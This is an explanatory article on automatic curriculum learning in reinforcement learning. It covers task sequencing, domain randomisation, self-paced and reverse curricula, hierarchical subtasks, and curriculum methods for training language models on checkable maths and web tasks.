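# Automatic curricula for reinforcement learning: how task choice, transfer and decomposition decide what an agent learns

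## What a curriculum is and why the order of practice matters

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and adjusts itself so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play Go, control robot arms and solve mathematics problems. An agent can learn only from what it attempts, so the choice of practice tasks strongly affects what it learns. A curriculum is a sequence of distributions over training tasks, which sets how likely the agent is to practise each task at each point in training. A person can write the whole sequence in advance, or a procedure can adapt it during training, in which case the curriculum is automatic.

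### A corridor of ten steps

Suppose an agent is in a corridor ten steps long with a goal at one end. At each step it has two possible actions, one right and one wrong, and a wrong action ends the attempt. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, in practice usually a neural network. The *return* is the total reward from one attempt (many systems discount later rewards, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives). A *task* is an environment together with its rewards and starting conditions. The *target task* is the one the agent is finally tested on, which here is walking the whole corridor from the end opposite the goal.

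An untrained agent in effect chooses at random between two actions at every step. The chance of ten right choices in a row is (1/2)^10, so random play reaches the goal once in 1,024 tries on average. The failures before that first success teach the agent nothing if it learns from reward alone, because it gets the same zero whether the wrong choice that ended the attempt came at the first step or the tenth.

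If practice instead begins one step from the goal, an agent that chooses by coin flip succeeds after two tries on average. Once it has mastered that step, it starts two steps away. It then has one unfamiliar choice to make, followed by one it already knows, so a first success again takes about two tries. Ten such stages take about 20 tries. Like the figure of 1,024, this count excludes the repetition needed for mastery after a first success.

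The *pass rate*, written p, is the share of attempts at a task that the current agent gets right. On the target task, p is initially about 0.001. Moving the starting point back one step at a time makes p one half at the beginning of every new stage.

Only part of this saving comes from the order of the stages. The usual baseline for a curriculum is *uniform sampling*, which draws training tasks at random with equal probability. Suppose each attempt starts at one of the ten positions, picked at random, and suppose (generously) that a single success teaches the agent every step along the way. An untrained agent then succeeds in about one try out of ten, mostly from the positions nearest the goal, and learns the whole corridor in about 68 tries. Including easy starts therefore reduces the number of tries from 1,024 to 68, and ordering them reduces it from 68 to 20. A *teacher*, the procedure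 or model that chooses the agent's next training tasks, should be judged by the second, smaller reduction.

Asada, Noda and colleagues (1996), in *Purposive Behavior Acquisition for a Real Robot by Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, generalized the corridor calculation. With m actions and k steps, an agent that starts at the far end needs about m^k tries in the worst case to reach the goal once, while an agent that starts beside the goal and has its starting point gradually moved back needs m × k in total. They wanted a robot with one camera and nine motor commands to shoot a ball into a goal, with a reward of 1 for scoring and 0 otherwise. When they placed the robot and the ball at arbitrary positions, the robot almost always crossed the field line without scoring, and learning had not converged after a week of computing.

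Asada and colleagues also noted that their calculation assumes the designer knows exactly how the states are ordered on the way to the goal, and that a designer who knew this would not need learning. For the real robot they used a rough ordering, such as by how large the goal looked in the camera image. Most curricula depend on a similar rough guess about what is easy.

### From animal training to machine learning

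Animal trainers have long started with easy tasks. Psychologists call this shaping, which *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* describes as the selective reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (2022), Skinner recalls shaping a pigeon to swipe at a ball in 1943, which "amazed us". *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea's move into machine learning to a 1985 paper by Selfridge and colleagues, whose program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, first with long, light poles and then with shorter, heavier ones.

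The best-known early result comes from *Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993), which trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language with nested relative clauses. Given the full language from the outset, the network failed even on its training sentences. It succeeded when training ran in five phases of 10,000 sentences, with the share of complex sentences rising from zero to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. It also succeeded on the full language when its memory was short at first and grew during training. Elman added that some problems are learned better with the full data from the start, and that a network shown only part of the data can learn the wrong generalisation.

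Four years later, Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, trained similar networks on six versions of such a language, 20 times each with simple sentences first and 20 times each with the complex mixture throughout. Starting with simple sentences did not give better results on any of the six versions, and gave worse results overall. Elman had begun with connection weights within 0.001 of zero, whereas Rohde and Plaut spread them between −1 and 1 and used a much lower learning rate. Differences like these may well explain why Elman's network could not learn the full language from the start and theirs could. If so, Elman's network failed partly because of its tuning, and the curriculum was compensating for a weak baseline.

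Bengio, Louradour and colleagues gave the practice its name in machine learning in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). In one of their experiments, a network warmed up on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It made the fewest errors on new images when the warm-up filled half of the 256 passes allowed. Because the warm-up also added images, the researchers separated the effect of order from that of extra data by training another network on both sets mixed together, which did significantly worse than the one trained in sequence.

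They also defined a curriculum as a series of stages that reweight the target distribution, meaning the distribution of examples on which the learner should finally do well. Each stage gives every example a weight between 0 and 1. The weights favour easy examples at first, never fall, and all reach 1 by the end, so the last stage is the target distribution. The mixture of examples must also grow more varied at every stage.

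The corridor example does not fit this definition. Its target distribution contains only one task, walking from the far end, and reweighting that distribution cannot add a task that starts beside the goal. Reinforcement learning often uses practice tasks that are not part of the final test, so it needs a wider definition.

### Two definitions for reinforcement learning

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) defines a curriculum as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each point stands for a body of experience, an arrow means "train on this before that", and every path ends at the target task. This allows one task to build on several others, as a university course can have several prerequisites. A curriculum can also be built within a single task by choosing the order in which the agent revisits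 its stored experience. In practice most researchers use the simplest case, a list of tasks, which is equivalent to a sequence of distributions over tasks that each put all their weight on one task.

On this account, curriculum learning has three parts. Task generation creates the practice tasks, sequencing orders them, and transfer carries what the agent learned in one task to the next. In the corridor, generation means setting nine nearer starting points, sequencing means taking the nearest first, and transfer is trivial because the same policy keeps training. Transfer is harder when the tasks differ in their actions or rewards. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) still treats this three-part division as generally accepted.

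Narvekar and colleagues also distinguish static curricula, which are fixed before training begins, from adaptive ones, which are worked out during training. Moving the corridor's start back after every 50 attempts would be static, while moving it back once the pass rate exceeds 90 percent would be adaptive, because nobody can know in advance when the agent will reach that rate.

Portelas and colleagues consider only adaptive curricula, and define automatic curriculum learning as mechanisms that learn to adjust the choice of training situations to the agent's abilities. The teacher is a function that takes in the training history so far and returns the next task. The best teacher maximises the agent's performance after N steps of training, averaged over the target tasks. This quantity is hard to optimise directly because each measurement takes a whole training run. Teachers therefore optimise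 a proxy that can be measured during training, such as how fast the agent is currently improving on a task. Experiments are needed to check whether the proxy leads to good performance on the target tasks.

The word "learn" in that definition excludes curricula that arise only as a by-product of other mechanisms, which Portelas and colleagues call emergent curricula. For example, any agent that improves reaches situations it could not reach before, so its experience grows harder with no teacher involved. Narvekar and colleagues do include curricula that emerge from several agents learning side by side, such as a game of hide-and-seek in which each team's successful strategy pushed the other team to find a counter-strategy. Self-play is harder to classify. An agent trains against present or past copies of itself, so its opponents get stronger because it does, which seems emergent. Portelas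 and colleagues nevertheless accept self-play as automatic curriculum learning because the training scheme organises the sequence of opponents.

### What a designer can vary

"Using a curriculum" can mean quite different interventions, and a designer can make each of them without the others.

A curriculum designer chooses which tasks to include, what order to put them in, and when the agent moves on to the next one. Narvekar and colleagues give the example of Quick Chess, a set of games for teaching children that starts with only pawns on a five-by-five board and then adds the king. The agent might move on after a fixed number of attempts or once its performance levels off. The designer can also keep the task the same and change only where the agent starts, as in the corridor example.

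The designer can also add extra rewards. Curiosity methods, for instance, reward the agent for visiting parts of the environment it is still uncertain about, and these rewards change as it explores. In competitive games, the designer can choose the opponents. Narvekar and colleagues describe how the developers of AlphaStar, a program that reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft, trained some agents solely to exploit the main agent's weaknesses.

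How finely the tasks are graded can determine whether an agent learns the hardest one. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) reports a small experiment with six environments of rising difficulty. Agents that started at the first, second, third or fourth environment and worked upwards all reached a 100 percent success rate on the sixth. An agent that also skipped the fourth, training only on the fifth and sixth, scored 0 percent. This is one experiment on one family of environments, and the cutoff will differ in other problems, but the all-or-nothing pattern is what we would expect from the corridor when rewards are rare.

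### Language models and checkable answers

Language models can get stuck in the same way. *RL with verifiable rewards*, a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, means training a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, with a fixed reward for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Most such systems, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), update the model with *GRPO*, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.73 and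 each wrong one about −0.58. The group average replaces a second network that older methods train to predict scores, which saves memory, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. But if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every difference from the average is zero and the scores produce no update. (The formula in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes a small constant that keeps the division stable, and a separate penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model still applies.) Even with 64 attempts, the group size *DeepSeekMath* used, an untrained agent starting from the far end of the corridor would score zero on all of them about 94 percent of the time.

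## Defining the target and widening the range of tasks

Before any curriculum can run, a designer must choose what the agent will face in its final test and which features of the environment a program may adjust to produce easier and harder versions of that test. A *context* is one complete setting of these adjustable features. In point mass, a benchmark where the agent steers a dot through a gate in a wall, the context is three numbers: the gate's position, the gate's width and the friction of the floor. For a maze, it could be the position of the goal, and for a walking robot, the slope, the height of the steps and the commanded speed. Each context defines one task, so a target such as "walk at any speed up to 2.5 metres per second on any of these slopes" is a distribution over contexts.

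The designer usually knows the target distribution, as *Self-Paced Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out. This distribution may cover every possible context or only some. Teachers that pick tasks by how fast the agent is improving, or that invent new levels, don't need to know it. The designer also decides whether the agent can observe the context. In *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, Sahraei Ardakani and Song (2026) hid the context in the point-mass task when it varied little, but revealed it when the gate's position varied widely, because one path could no longer work for every gate position.

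### Fixed stages and random settings

The simplest curriculum is a series of increasingly difficult stages, in which the agent advances when its performance passes a threshold. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Li and Hutter, 2026) describes a version that Rudin and colleagues designed for legged robots. Many simulated robots train simultaneously with the same policy, each on its own patch of terrain, and each moves to a harder or easier patch of the same type depending on how well it does.

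Other designers raise the difficulty on a fixed schedule, regardless of the agent's performance. Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot running over flat ground. The top commanded speed started at about 1.4 metres per second, passed 2.5 at training iteration 1,000 and levelled off near 4. The robot improved quickly at low speeds. Once it received faster commands, its failures on them contaminated the training data, it practised less at easy speeds, and it became much worse at speeds it had already learned. A promotion threshold might have prevented this, but thresholds and schedules both need a single scale from easy to hard, which may not exist when there are several settings. For instance, it is unclear whether walking slowly up stairs is harder than running on gravel.

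In *domain randomisation*, the designer picks a fixed range for each setting, and every attempt draws its settings at random from those ranges, without using the scale. The method is usually used to train a policy in a simulator before running it on a real robot. No simulator matches reality exactly, so the designer hopes that a policy that copes with the whole range will also cope with the real robot. In OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), a vision network trained on unvaried simulated images misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees on real images. With randomised training images, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

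Someone still has to choose the ranges. Ranges that are too narrow may exclude real-world conditions, but an untrained agent may rarely succeed if they are too wide. OpenAI had spent months tuning the ranges by hand for an earlier project.

### Automatic domain randomisation

OpenAI's replacement, *automatic domain randomisation*, starts with no variation in the simulated physics. Every setting sits at a value calibrated against the real hand, so the lower and upper edges of its range coincide. Training then repeats these steps:

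1. In about half of the attempts, the program draws every setting from its current range and simply trains the policy.
2. In the other half, it picks one setting at random, fixes it at its lower or upper edge, and draws all the others from their ranges. It records how many goals the hand reaches in that attempt, up to a maximum of 50.
3. When an edge has collected 240 such results, the program averages them. An average of 20 or more moves the edge outwards by 0.02, an average of 10 or less moves it inwards by 0.02, and anything between leaves it alone.
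4. The program clears that edge's results and starts collecting again.

The simulator multiplies the size of the cube by e^(0.15λ), where λ is the setting. Suppose the upper edge of λ is at 0.10, which makes the cube 1.5 percent larger than normal, and the hand averages 23 goals per attempt at that size. The edge moves to 0.12, or 1.8 percent larger. The next 240 attempts average 14 goals, so the edge stays. Meanwhile, the range for friction has widened, and because the edge tests draw friction from its current range, the larger cube now sometimes has a more slippery surface. The next average is 9, and the edge returns to 0.10. So an edge can retreat even though the policy has not become worse, because the other settings have made the test harder.

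The process is slow. OpenAI capped the edges at 4, where the cube would be 82 percent larger than normal. Moving one edge of one setting from zero to that cap would take 200 successful rounds, or 48,000 tests.

To check whether the wider ranges helped, OpenAI used a simpler task in which the hand turns a block to one orientation after another, up to 50 in a row. Two policies trained for nearly 14 days each, with the same network and computing power. The one with hand-picked ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. The one with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. The real-hand averages come from ten trials per policy. The comparison somewhat favors the automatic method, because OpenAI had not retuned the hand-picked ranges after changing the hardware. Its earlier hand-tuned policy had averaged 18.8 on the old setup but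 only 4.0 on the new one. A much longer run with automatic ranges and more computing power averaged 32.0. The results are stronger evidence that the method saves tuning work than that it beats careful tuning with the same computing power.

In a second experiment, learning speed depended on whether the ranges grew during training, as well as on how wide they were. OpenAI took four sets of ranges that the automatic method had produced, from small to very large, and trained new policies from scratch with each set held fixed. All of them improved more slowly on a common simulated test than a policy whose ranges grew during training, and the wider the fixed ranges, the slower the improvement.

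On the Rubik's Cube, the best policy completed a full scramble of 26 face turns and 17 flips in two trials out of ten, and at least half of it in six. Scrambling a solved cube is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled one. Sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. When the policy relied on cameras alone, it completed no full scrambles and got halfway in two trials. Training used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

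### Moving towards a known target

Automatic domain randomisation widens every range in both directions, wherever performance allows. A designer who knows the target distribution can aim for it. *Self-paced* methods start with a distribution of easy tasks and shift it towards the target only as fast as the agent's returns permit. *Self-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) does this by maximising return minus a penalty for the gap between the practice and target distributions, and the weight of the penalty grows during training. A later version replaces the growing weight with a floor on return, which Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, write as follows:

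minimise D(p, μ), subject to J(p) ≥ δ and D(p, q) ≤ ε

Here p is the next practice distribution, q is the current one and μ is the target. J(p) is the agent's average return on tasks from p, and δ is the floor. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The last condition keeps each shift small. The teacher has to estimate J(p) before the agent has practised on p, and *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Self-Paced Learning with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the estimate may be badly wrong for tasks the agent has rarely met.

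Sahraei Ardakani and Song restrict the practice distribution to a bell curve and split the update in two. If average return is below the floor, the curve moves towards contexts where the agent does well. Once the floor is met, it moves towards the target. The bell curve lets them calculate each move with a formula, where older self-paced methods run a slower and less stable numerical search. They compared success rates with those of an agent that trained on the target distribution throughout:

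| Environment (context hidden) | Target tasks only | Older self-paced method | Bell-curve method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 37% | 99% | 100% |
| Lunar Lander | 89% | 88% | 90% |
| Ball catching | 7% | 21% | 31% |

The curriculum made little difference in Lunar Lander, where the agent gets rewards for approaching the landing pad and so learns something from most attempts. In ball catching, a robot arm gets a positive reward only when it catches the ball. As in the corridor problem, random movement almost never earns the reward, but the curriculum can begin with balls thrown to where the arm already is. The new method clearly beat the older one only in ball catching. In a version of point mass with the context visible, the older method did slightly better, with 99.9 percent to the new method's 98.4.

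Klink and colleagues show that a curriculum can meet a floor on *average* return without including any tasks of intermediate difficulty. If the floor is 0.5 and success earns 1, a distribution split evenly between tasks the agent always solves and tasks it never solves meets the floor exactly. They describe two remedies. One requires the agent's return on every practice task to meet the floor. The other fixes the whole path from easy tasks to target tasks in advance and uses the agent's performance only to decide how fast to move along it.

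### When nearby settings are not similar tasks

Both remedies depend on a measure of distance between tasks, and a poor measure can make them fail. Klink and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 grid where the agent had to get around a long wall and the curriculum set the goal's position. With distance measured along the shortest walkable route, both methods reached a return of about 0.6 on the target tasks, but with straight-line distance, return stayed between 0 and 0.03. A straight line takes the goals through the wall, so a small change in a goal's coordinates can require a completely different route. Klink and colleagues also tried treating two goals as close if the best possible policy would earn similar returns on them. The basic form of this measure gave a return of 0.55 with the fixed path but 0 with the floor on every task, probably because two goals can be equally far away in opposite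 directions.

Measuring the walkable route requires a map, and a designer who knew that much would not need learning. Asada and colleagues raised the same objection to their own calculation. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Measurable Task Representation Learning*, try to learn the distance from the agent's experience instead. One network compresses each step of a successful attempt into a few numbers, and two others must reconstruct the reward and the next state from those numbers. Combining the numbers over the whole attempt gives the task a position in a learned space, where tasks that play out similarly should lie close together. A further network translates positions back into contexts, so the teacher can pick a point between a mastered task and the target and turn it into a maze.

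In one maze, two goals were two squares apart but on opposite sides of a wall. The learned space placed them further apart than two goals six squares apart on the same side. Over eight grid mazes, with five training runs each, the method reached a return of 0.75 on the target sooner than the alternatives. In one of these mazes, the goals of a straight-line curriculum got stuck against a wall, while those of the learned curriculum moved to the gap and then on to the target.

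The method cannot interpolate towards the target until the agent has succeeded there at least once. Before that, it adds random noise to mastered tasks that seem closest to the agent's best attempt at the target, so the learned distance is least reliable when the target is hardest to reach. The curriculum also supplied only a quarter of the practice tasks in the grid mazes, and uniform sampling supplied the rest. When Wen and colleagues raised the curriculum's share to 75 percent or more in two of their environments, the agent learned more slowly. The broad mixture of tasks around the curriculum must therefore account for some of the method's success.

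### When part of the range is out of reach

The methods so far assume that the agent can eventually master the target. Li and colleagues drop this assumption in their main experiment, which trained ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, on rough terrain. They combined five bands of forward speed, six bands of turning speed, five terrain types and four grades of terrain into 600 tasks with no obvious order. Some combinations, such as taking the tallest stairs at full speed while turning sharply, may be impossible for this robot under any policy. The aim was therefore for the robot to master as many tasks as possible and to perform well on those it mastered.

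The teacher used by Li and colleagues more often picks tasks on which reward has recently risen. A task that the robot always fails shows no rise, so the robot practises it less than a task on which it is improving. A task counted as solved if the robot stayed up for more than 900 steps and kept its tracking errors for forward and turning speed below 30 percent. The policy solved 80 percent of the tasks within 1,500 training iterations, a level that most of the alternatives had not reached after 3,000. Li and colleagues also report higher rewards than the alternatives, but they calculated these only on tasks that their own method had solved by the end, which biases the reward comparison, though not the success rate, in its favour. A version of the policy adapted to noisy terrain maps ran on the real robot at up to 2.5 metres per second on stairs, slopes and gravel.

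We cannot tell from the experiment whether the remaining tasks are impossible or only unlearned. The difference matters for any teacher that favours tasks the agent fails. In the flat-ground experiment, Li and colleagues included a teacher that favoured the tasks with the lowest rewards. Like uniform sampling, it spent practice on speeds where the robot consistently failed, and the robot learned little from that practice.

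### How the faults show up in training

Training can appear to go well even if the adjustable settings miss what makes the target hard. The ranges widen and returns stay high, and only a test on the target reveals the problem. OpenAI's two block-turning policies scored almost the same in simulation, and the one that failed on the real hand had the slightly higher score. Widening the existing ranges does not help if the simulator omits the relevant effect. OpenAI partly addressed this by having small neural networks with random weights, redrawn for each attempt, disturb the hand's movements and push on the object. This method transferred better between simulated environments than using networks trained as opponents, which OpenAI attributes to the random networks' greater variety.

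A misleading measure of distance between tasks is easier to spot, because the curriculum stalls. The practice distribution stops shifting at the same point across runs, and the agent passes almost none of the tasks in each new batch beyond that point.

Impossible tasks can also stall a curriculum. Suppose 40 percent of the target tasks are impossible, and success earns 1 and failure 0. Even a perfect agent averages only 0.6 on the target, so a self-paced curriculum with a floor of 0.7 never reaches the target distribution. Sahraei Ardakani and Song prove that their distribution converges to the target only if the agent can meet the floor. With a floor of 0.5, the curriculum can reach the target, but it then wastes 40 percent of its attempts on impossible tasks. The average return levels off at 0.6 or below, just as it would if the agent had stopped learning.

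Recording returns separately for each task helps distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones. The return on an impossible task stays at zero throughout training. The return on a hard but possible task may also stay at zero for a long time, but it should rise once the agent has mastered similar tasks. A task with zero return is therefore more likely to be impossible if the agent succeeds at similar tasks than if it fails at those too. Where a program can detect impossible tasks, removing them before training is safer. Wen and colleagues did this for every method they compared in the grid mazes, discarding layouts in which, for example, the key lay behind the door it opened.

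## Splitting a hard task into subtasks

Besides changing a task's settings, a designer can split it into *subtasks*, parts that each have their own end condition and often their own reward. A robot that has to put a mug in a microwave and close the door could separately practise grasping the mug, placing it inside and closing the door. Each part takes fewer steps than the whole, so an untrained agent is more likely to complete it by chance. But someone has to decide where to split the task, and combining good solutions to the parts does not always produce a good solution to the whole.

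### Options

An *option* is a skill that an agent can choose as if it were a single action. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option by a start condition (the states in which the agent may choose it), a policy that picks the actions while it runs, and an end condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, an option for opening doors is available only when there is a door. Its policy has the agent reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends once the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step, so the agent can learn to choose among skills and single actions with the same rule.

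The rule updates Q(s, o), the return the agent expects if it chooses option o in state s. Suppose the option runs for k steps, collects reward r on the way and stops in state s′. The agent then moves Q(s, o) towards

r + γ^k × (the highest Q value available in s′)

where γ, the discount factor, is the number between 0 and 1 by which each step of delay multiplies a reward.

Sutton and colleagues tried this in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where a third of all moves went in the wrong direction. They gave a planning program two options per room, one for walking to each of its hallways. When the goal was a hallway, the program found the best route from every square after two passes over the grid. When it could plan only with single steps, it had found routes only from squares within two steps of the goal after the same number of passes.

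They then put the goal in the middle of a room, where no option led. An agent that learned by trial and error with only the hallway options still found the goal sooner at first, but in the long run it did worse than agents that could also take single steps. Too many options, or badly chosen ones, can slow planning down. The agent was also given its skills, so the experiment shows how much good skills help but not how to get them.

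### When the best parts make a worse whole

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000), the programmer specifies only when each subtask ends and how good each ending is, and the agent learns the policies. Subtasks call one another like subroutines in a program. In the main example, a taxi picks up a passenger and delivers them, and both jobs call the same subtask for driving to a location.

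MAXQ splits the expected return in the same way:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the return while subtask a runs from state s, and C(i, s, a) is the expected return from the rest of the larger task i after a finishes. Suppose every action has a reward of −1, a delivery adds 20, and the taxi is one step from its passenger. Fetching the passenger takes one move and one pickup, so V is −2. The delivery then takes seven moves and one drop-off, so C is 20 − 8 = 12, and the total value of the state is 10. The best way to drive somewhere does not depend on who is in the taxi, so the agent can ignore the passenger, learn driving once and reuse the result. With this kind of reuse, MAXQ learned substantially faster than a standard method on the undivided task.

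Solving each subtask separately can produce a worse solution to the whole task. Suppose a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and then walk to a goal in as few steps as possible. The near door is 3 steps away and leaves 10 more steps to the goal. The far door is 5 steps away and leaves 4. The best policy for "leave the room" takes the near door, which is closer, and the best policy for "walk to the goal" then takes 10 steps. Each policy is optimal for its own subtask, but together they take 13 steps, while the route through the far door takes 9.

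Dietterich, who uses a similar room, calls such a solution *recursively optimal*, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best one given the policies of the subtasks below it. A *hierarchically optimal* solution earns the most reward that the chosen subtasks allow. The programmer can get one here by adding an extra reward of −10 at the near door and −4 at the far one. The total for leaving the room is then −13 through the near door and −9 through the far one, so the agent picks the far door. But those extra rewards are based on the lengths of the second half of the route, which the agent was supposed to discover. An earlier method starts with guesses for them and alternates between learning and correcting the guesses, but it is not always faster than solving the whole task in one piece.

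A careless end condition can do more damage. Suppose the subtask for the second room counts as finished when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares, the quickest way to finish is to go back through a door. The robot then walks from room to room forever, completing a subtask each time.

### Starting near the goal and moving back

A designer who knows only what success looks like can still cut a task up by distance from the goal. The corridor curriculum did this by hand, but nobody can list the positions of a seven-jointed robot arm in order of difficulty. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, generate the starting positions automatically:

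1. The program begins with a list that holds a single goal state, such as a key already turned in its lock.
2. It repeatedly resets the simulator to a state on the list and takes 50 random actions, until it has collected 10,000 states. It draws 200 of these as new starts.
3. The agent trains from the 200 new starts and from 100 older ones, which keep it from forgetting what it has learned.
4. The program keeps the starts from which the agent succeeded between 10 and 90 percent of the time, and returns to step 2.

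Taking random actions is safer than changing the joint angles directly, which could put the arm inside the table. It also gives a sensible measure of closeness, since two states are close if a few actions lead from one to the other.

In one test, a simulated arm had to insert a key, rotate it 90 degrees, push it forward and rotate it back. In another, it had to lower a ring onto a tight-fitting peg. With uniform sampling over all starting positions, the arm succeeded about 2 percent of the time with the key and 10 percent with the ring, almost always when the object began nearly in place. With the reverse curriculum, it learned to succeed from distant starts too. A version that skipped the filter in step 4 learned more slowly but still beat uniform sampling, so expanding outwards from the goal and choosing partly mastered starts both helped.

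The method needs a simulator that can reset to any state, one example of success, and a task that random actions can undo. The last condition rules out many tasks, such as cracking an egg, because random actions cannot make a broken egg whole. The starting states also spread out from the goal in every direction, which wastes practice if the real starting state is far away in a known direction.

### Starting from part of a correct solution

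The same idea applies to reasoning problems, because a language model can continue from a partly written solution. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows the model all but the last steps of a correct solution and rewards it for reaching the right answer. It then reveals fewer steps, moving the starting point back towards the problem alone. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) notes a weakness of this method, which is that it cuts solutions without clear step markers into a fixed number of pieces, for instance five, however long or hard the problem is.

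Another drawback is that the model practises only in situations that the known solution passes through. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Depth Before Breadth* using WebShop, a simulated online shop where a language model must find and buy the product a customer describes. A small model trained only with a reverse curriculum succeeded on 68.8 percent of tasks. A second stage, in which it began at the real start and practised from wherever its own actions took it, raised this to 74.7 percent.

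They then changed how the model gets credit. Their method splits each attempt into a beginning and an ending, and tries two endings from every situation that a beginning reaches. Suppose two of four beginnings reach page A, where both endings succeed, and the other two reach page B, where one ending succeeds and one fails. The success rate is 1 from A and 0.5 from B, so the average over the four beginnings is 0.75. Beginnings that led to A therefore get +0.25 and those that led to B get −0.25. The successful ending from B gets +1 and the failed one gets −1. The endings from A get no credit because they did equally well. The model thus learns to reach situations it can already finish from, and these may be only a few actions away even when the goal is distant.

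Success reached 80.2 percent when both stages used this credit rule. Du and colleagues calculated the spread for the full method by testing one trained model three times, so the smaller intermediate gains might not recur in a second training run. The method also needs a successful example for every training task and an environment that can restart partway through a task.

### POPE and the trouble with mixing in easy problems

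Reverse curricula move the starting point back in stages. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, found that a capable reasoning model can do without the stages. They used the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct. With 32 attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than half of about 17,000 maths problems. For their hard set, they picked 256 problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts.

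They first tried to make the model explore more widely. A bonus for unpredictable wording and larger updates on rare successes made its output increasingly random but didn't help it solve more of the hard problems. Rewarding the model for getting at least one of several attempts right did worse than ordinary training.

POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) gives the model the opening of a human-written solution to each hard problem. To choose the opening, the program tests several lengths and keeps the shortest one from which the untrained model reaches the right answer at least once. If none works, it takes a random opening of less than a quarter of the solution. Training then uses two versions of each problem in equal numbers, one bare and one with the opening attached and an instruction to build on it. The model trains only on what it writes itself and is never trained to copy the human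 text. Each problem's opening stays the same length throughout training.

The table gives success rates in percent. The hard-set columns show how often the model solved its own training problems in one attempt, and at least once in 16 attempts. AIME and HMMT are maths competitions used as separate tests, scored here on one attempt.

| Training problems | Hard set, 1 attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
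|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard, with guidance | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| Hard, with guidance + 256 easy | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard, with guidance + 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

Without guidance, adding 1,000 easy problems to the training mix cut single-attempt success on the hard set from 13.6 to 2.2 percent. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*. Once a model solves some problems part of the time, those problems supply nearly all the reward. Because one network handles every problem, the updates that perfect those can slow or undo progress on the rest. When the researchers trained on just one hard and one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem made the hard one take far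 longer to learn than it did alone. A closely related one did less harm, but the paper is inconsistent on whether it helped slightly or still slowed learning.

This result is limited evidence against the idea that easy problems prepare a model for hard ones. The easy problems stayed in the mixture throughout, so the experiment did not test a curriculum that drops them once the model has mastered them. Whether easy problems hurt also depends on the target. On AIME, which is closer to them in difficulty, they raised the score from 49.6 to 61.9 percent, while guidance alone raised it to 53.1.

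Qu and colleagues think that practice with hints helps on problems without them because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so a model working from a hint also practises in situations it could have reached unaided. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or rephrase anything in the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them, as this explanation predicts.

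Imitating the human solutions worked badly. A model trained to copy them in full solved 2.0 percent of the hard set, and its AIME score fell to 33.9 percent, well below the untrained model's score.

### Letting a language model make the cuts

Human solutions are expensive, and some problems have none. In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) instead have the model rewrite each hard problem as several easier ones, rewrite those again, and practise on the results. They used integrals because a program can check an answer numerically without knowing the solution. The easier problems are variants of the original, not steps towards solving it, so practising on them helps only if the skill carries over.

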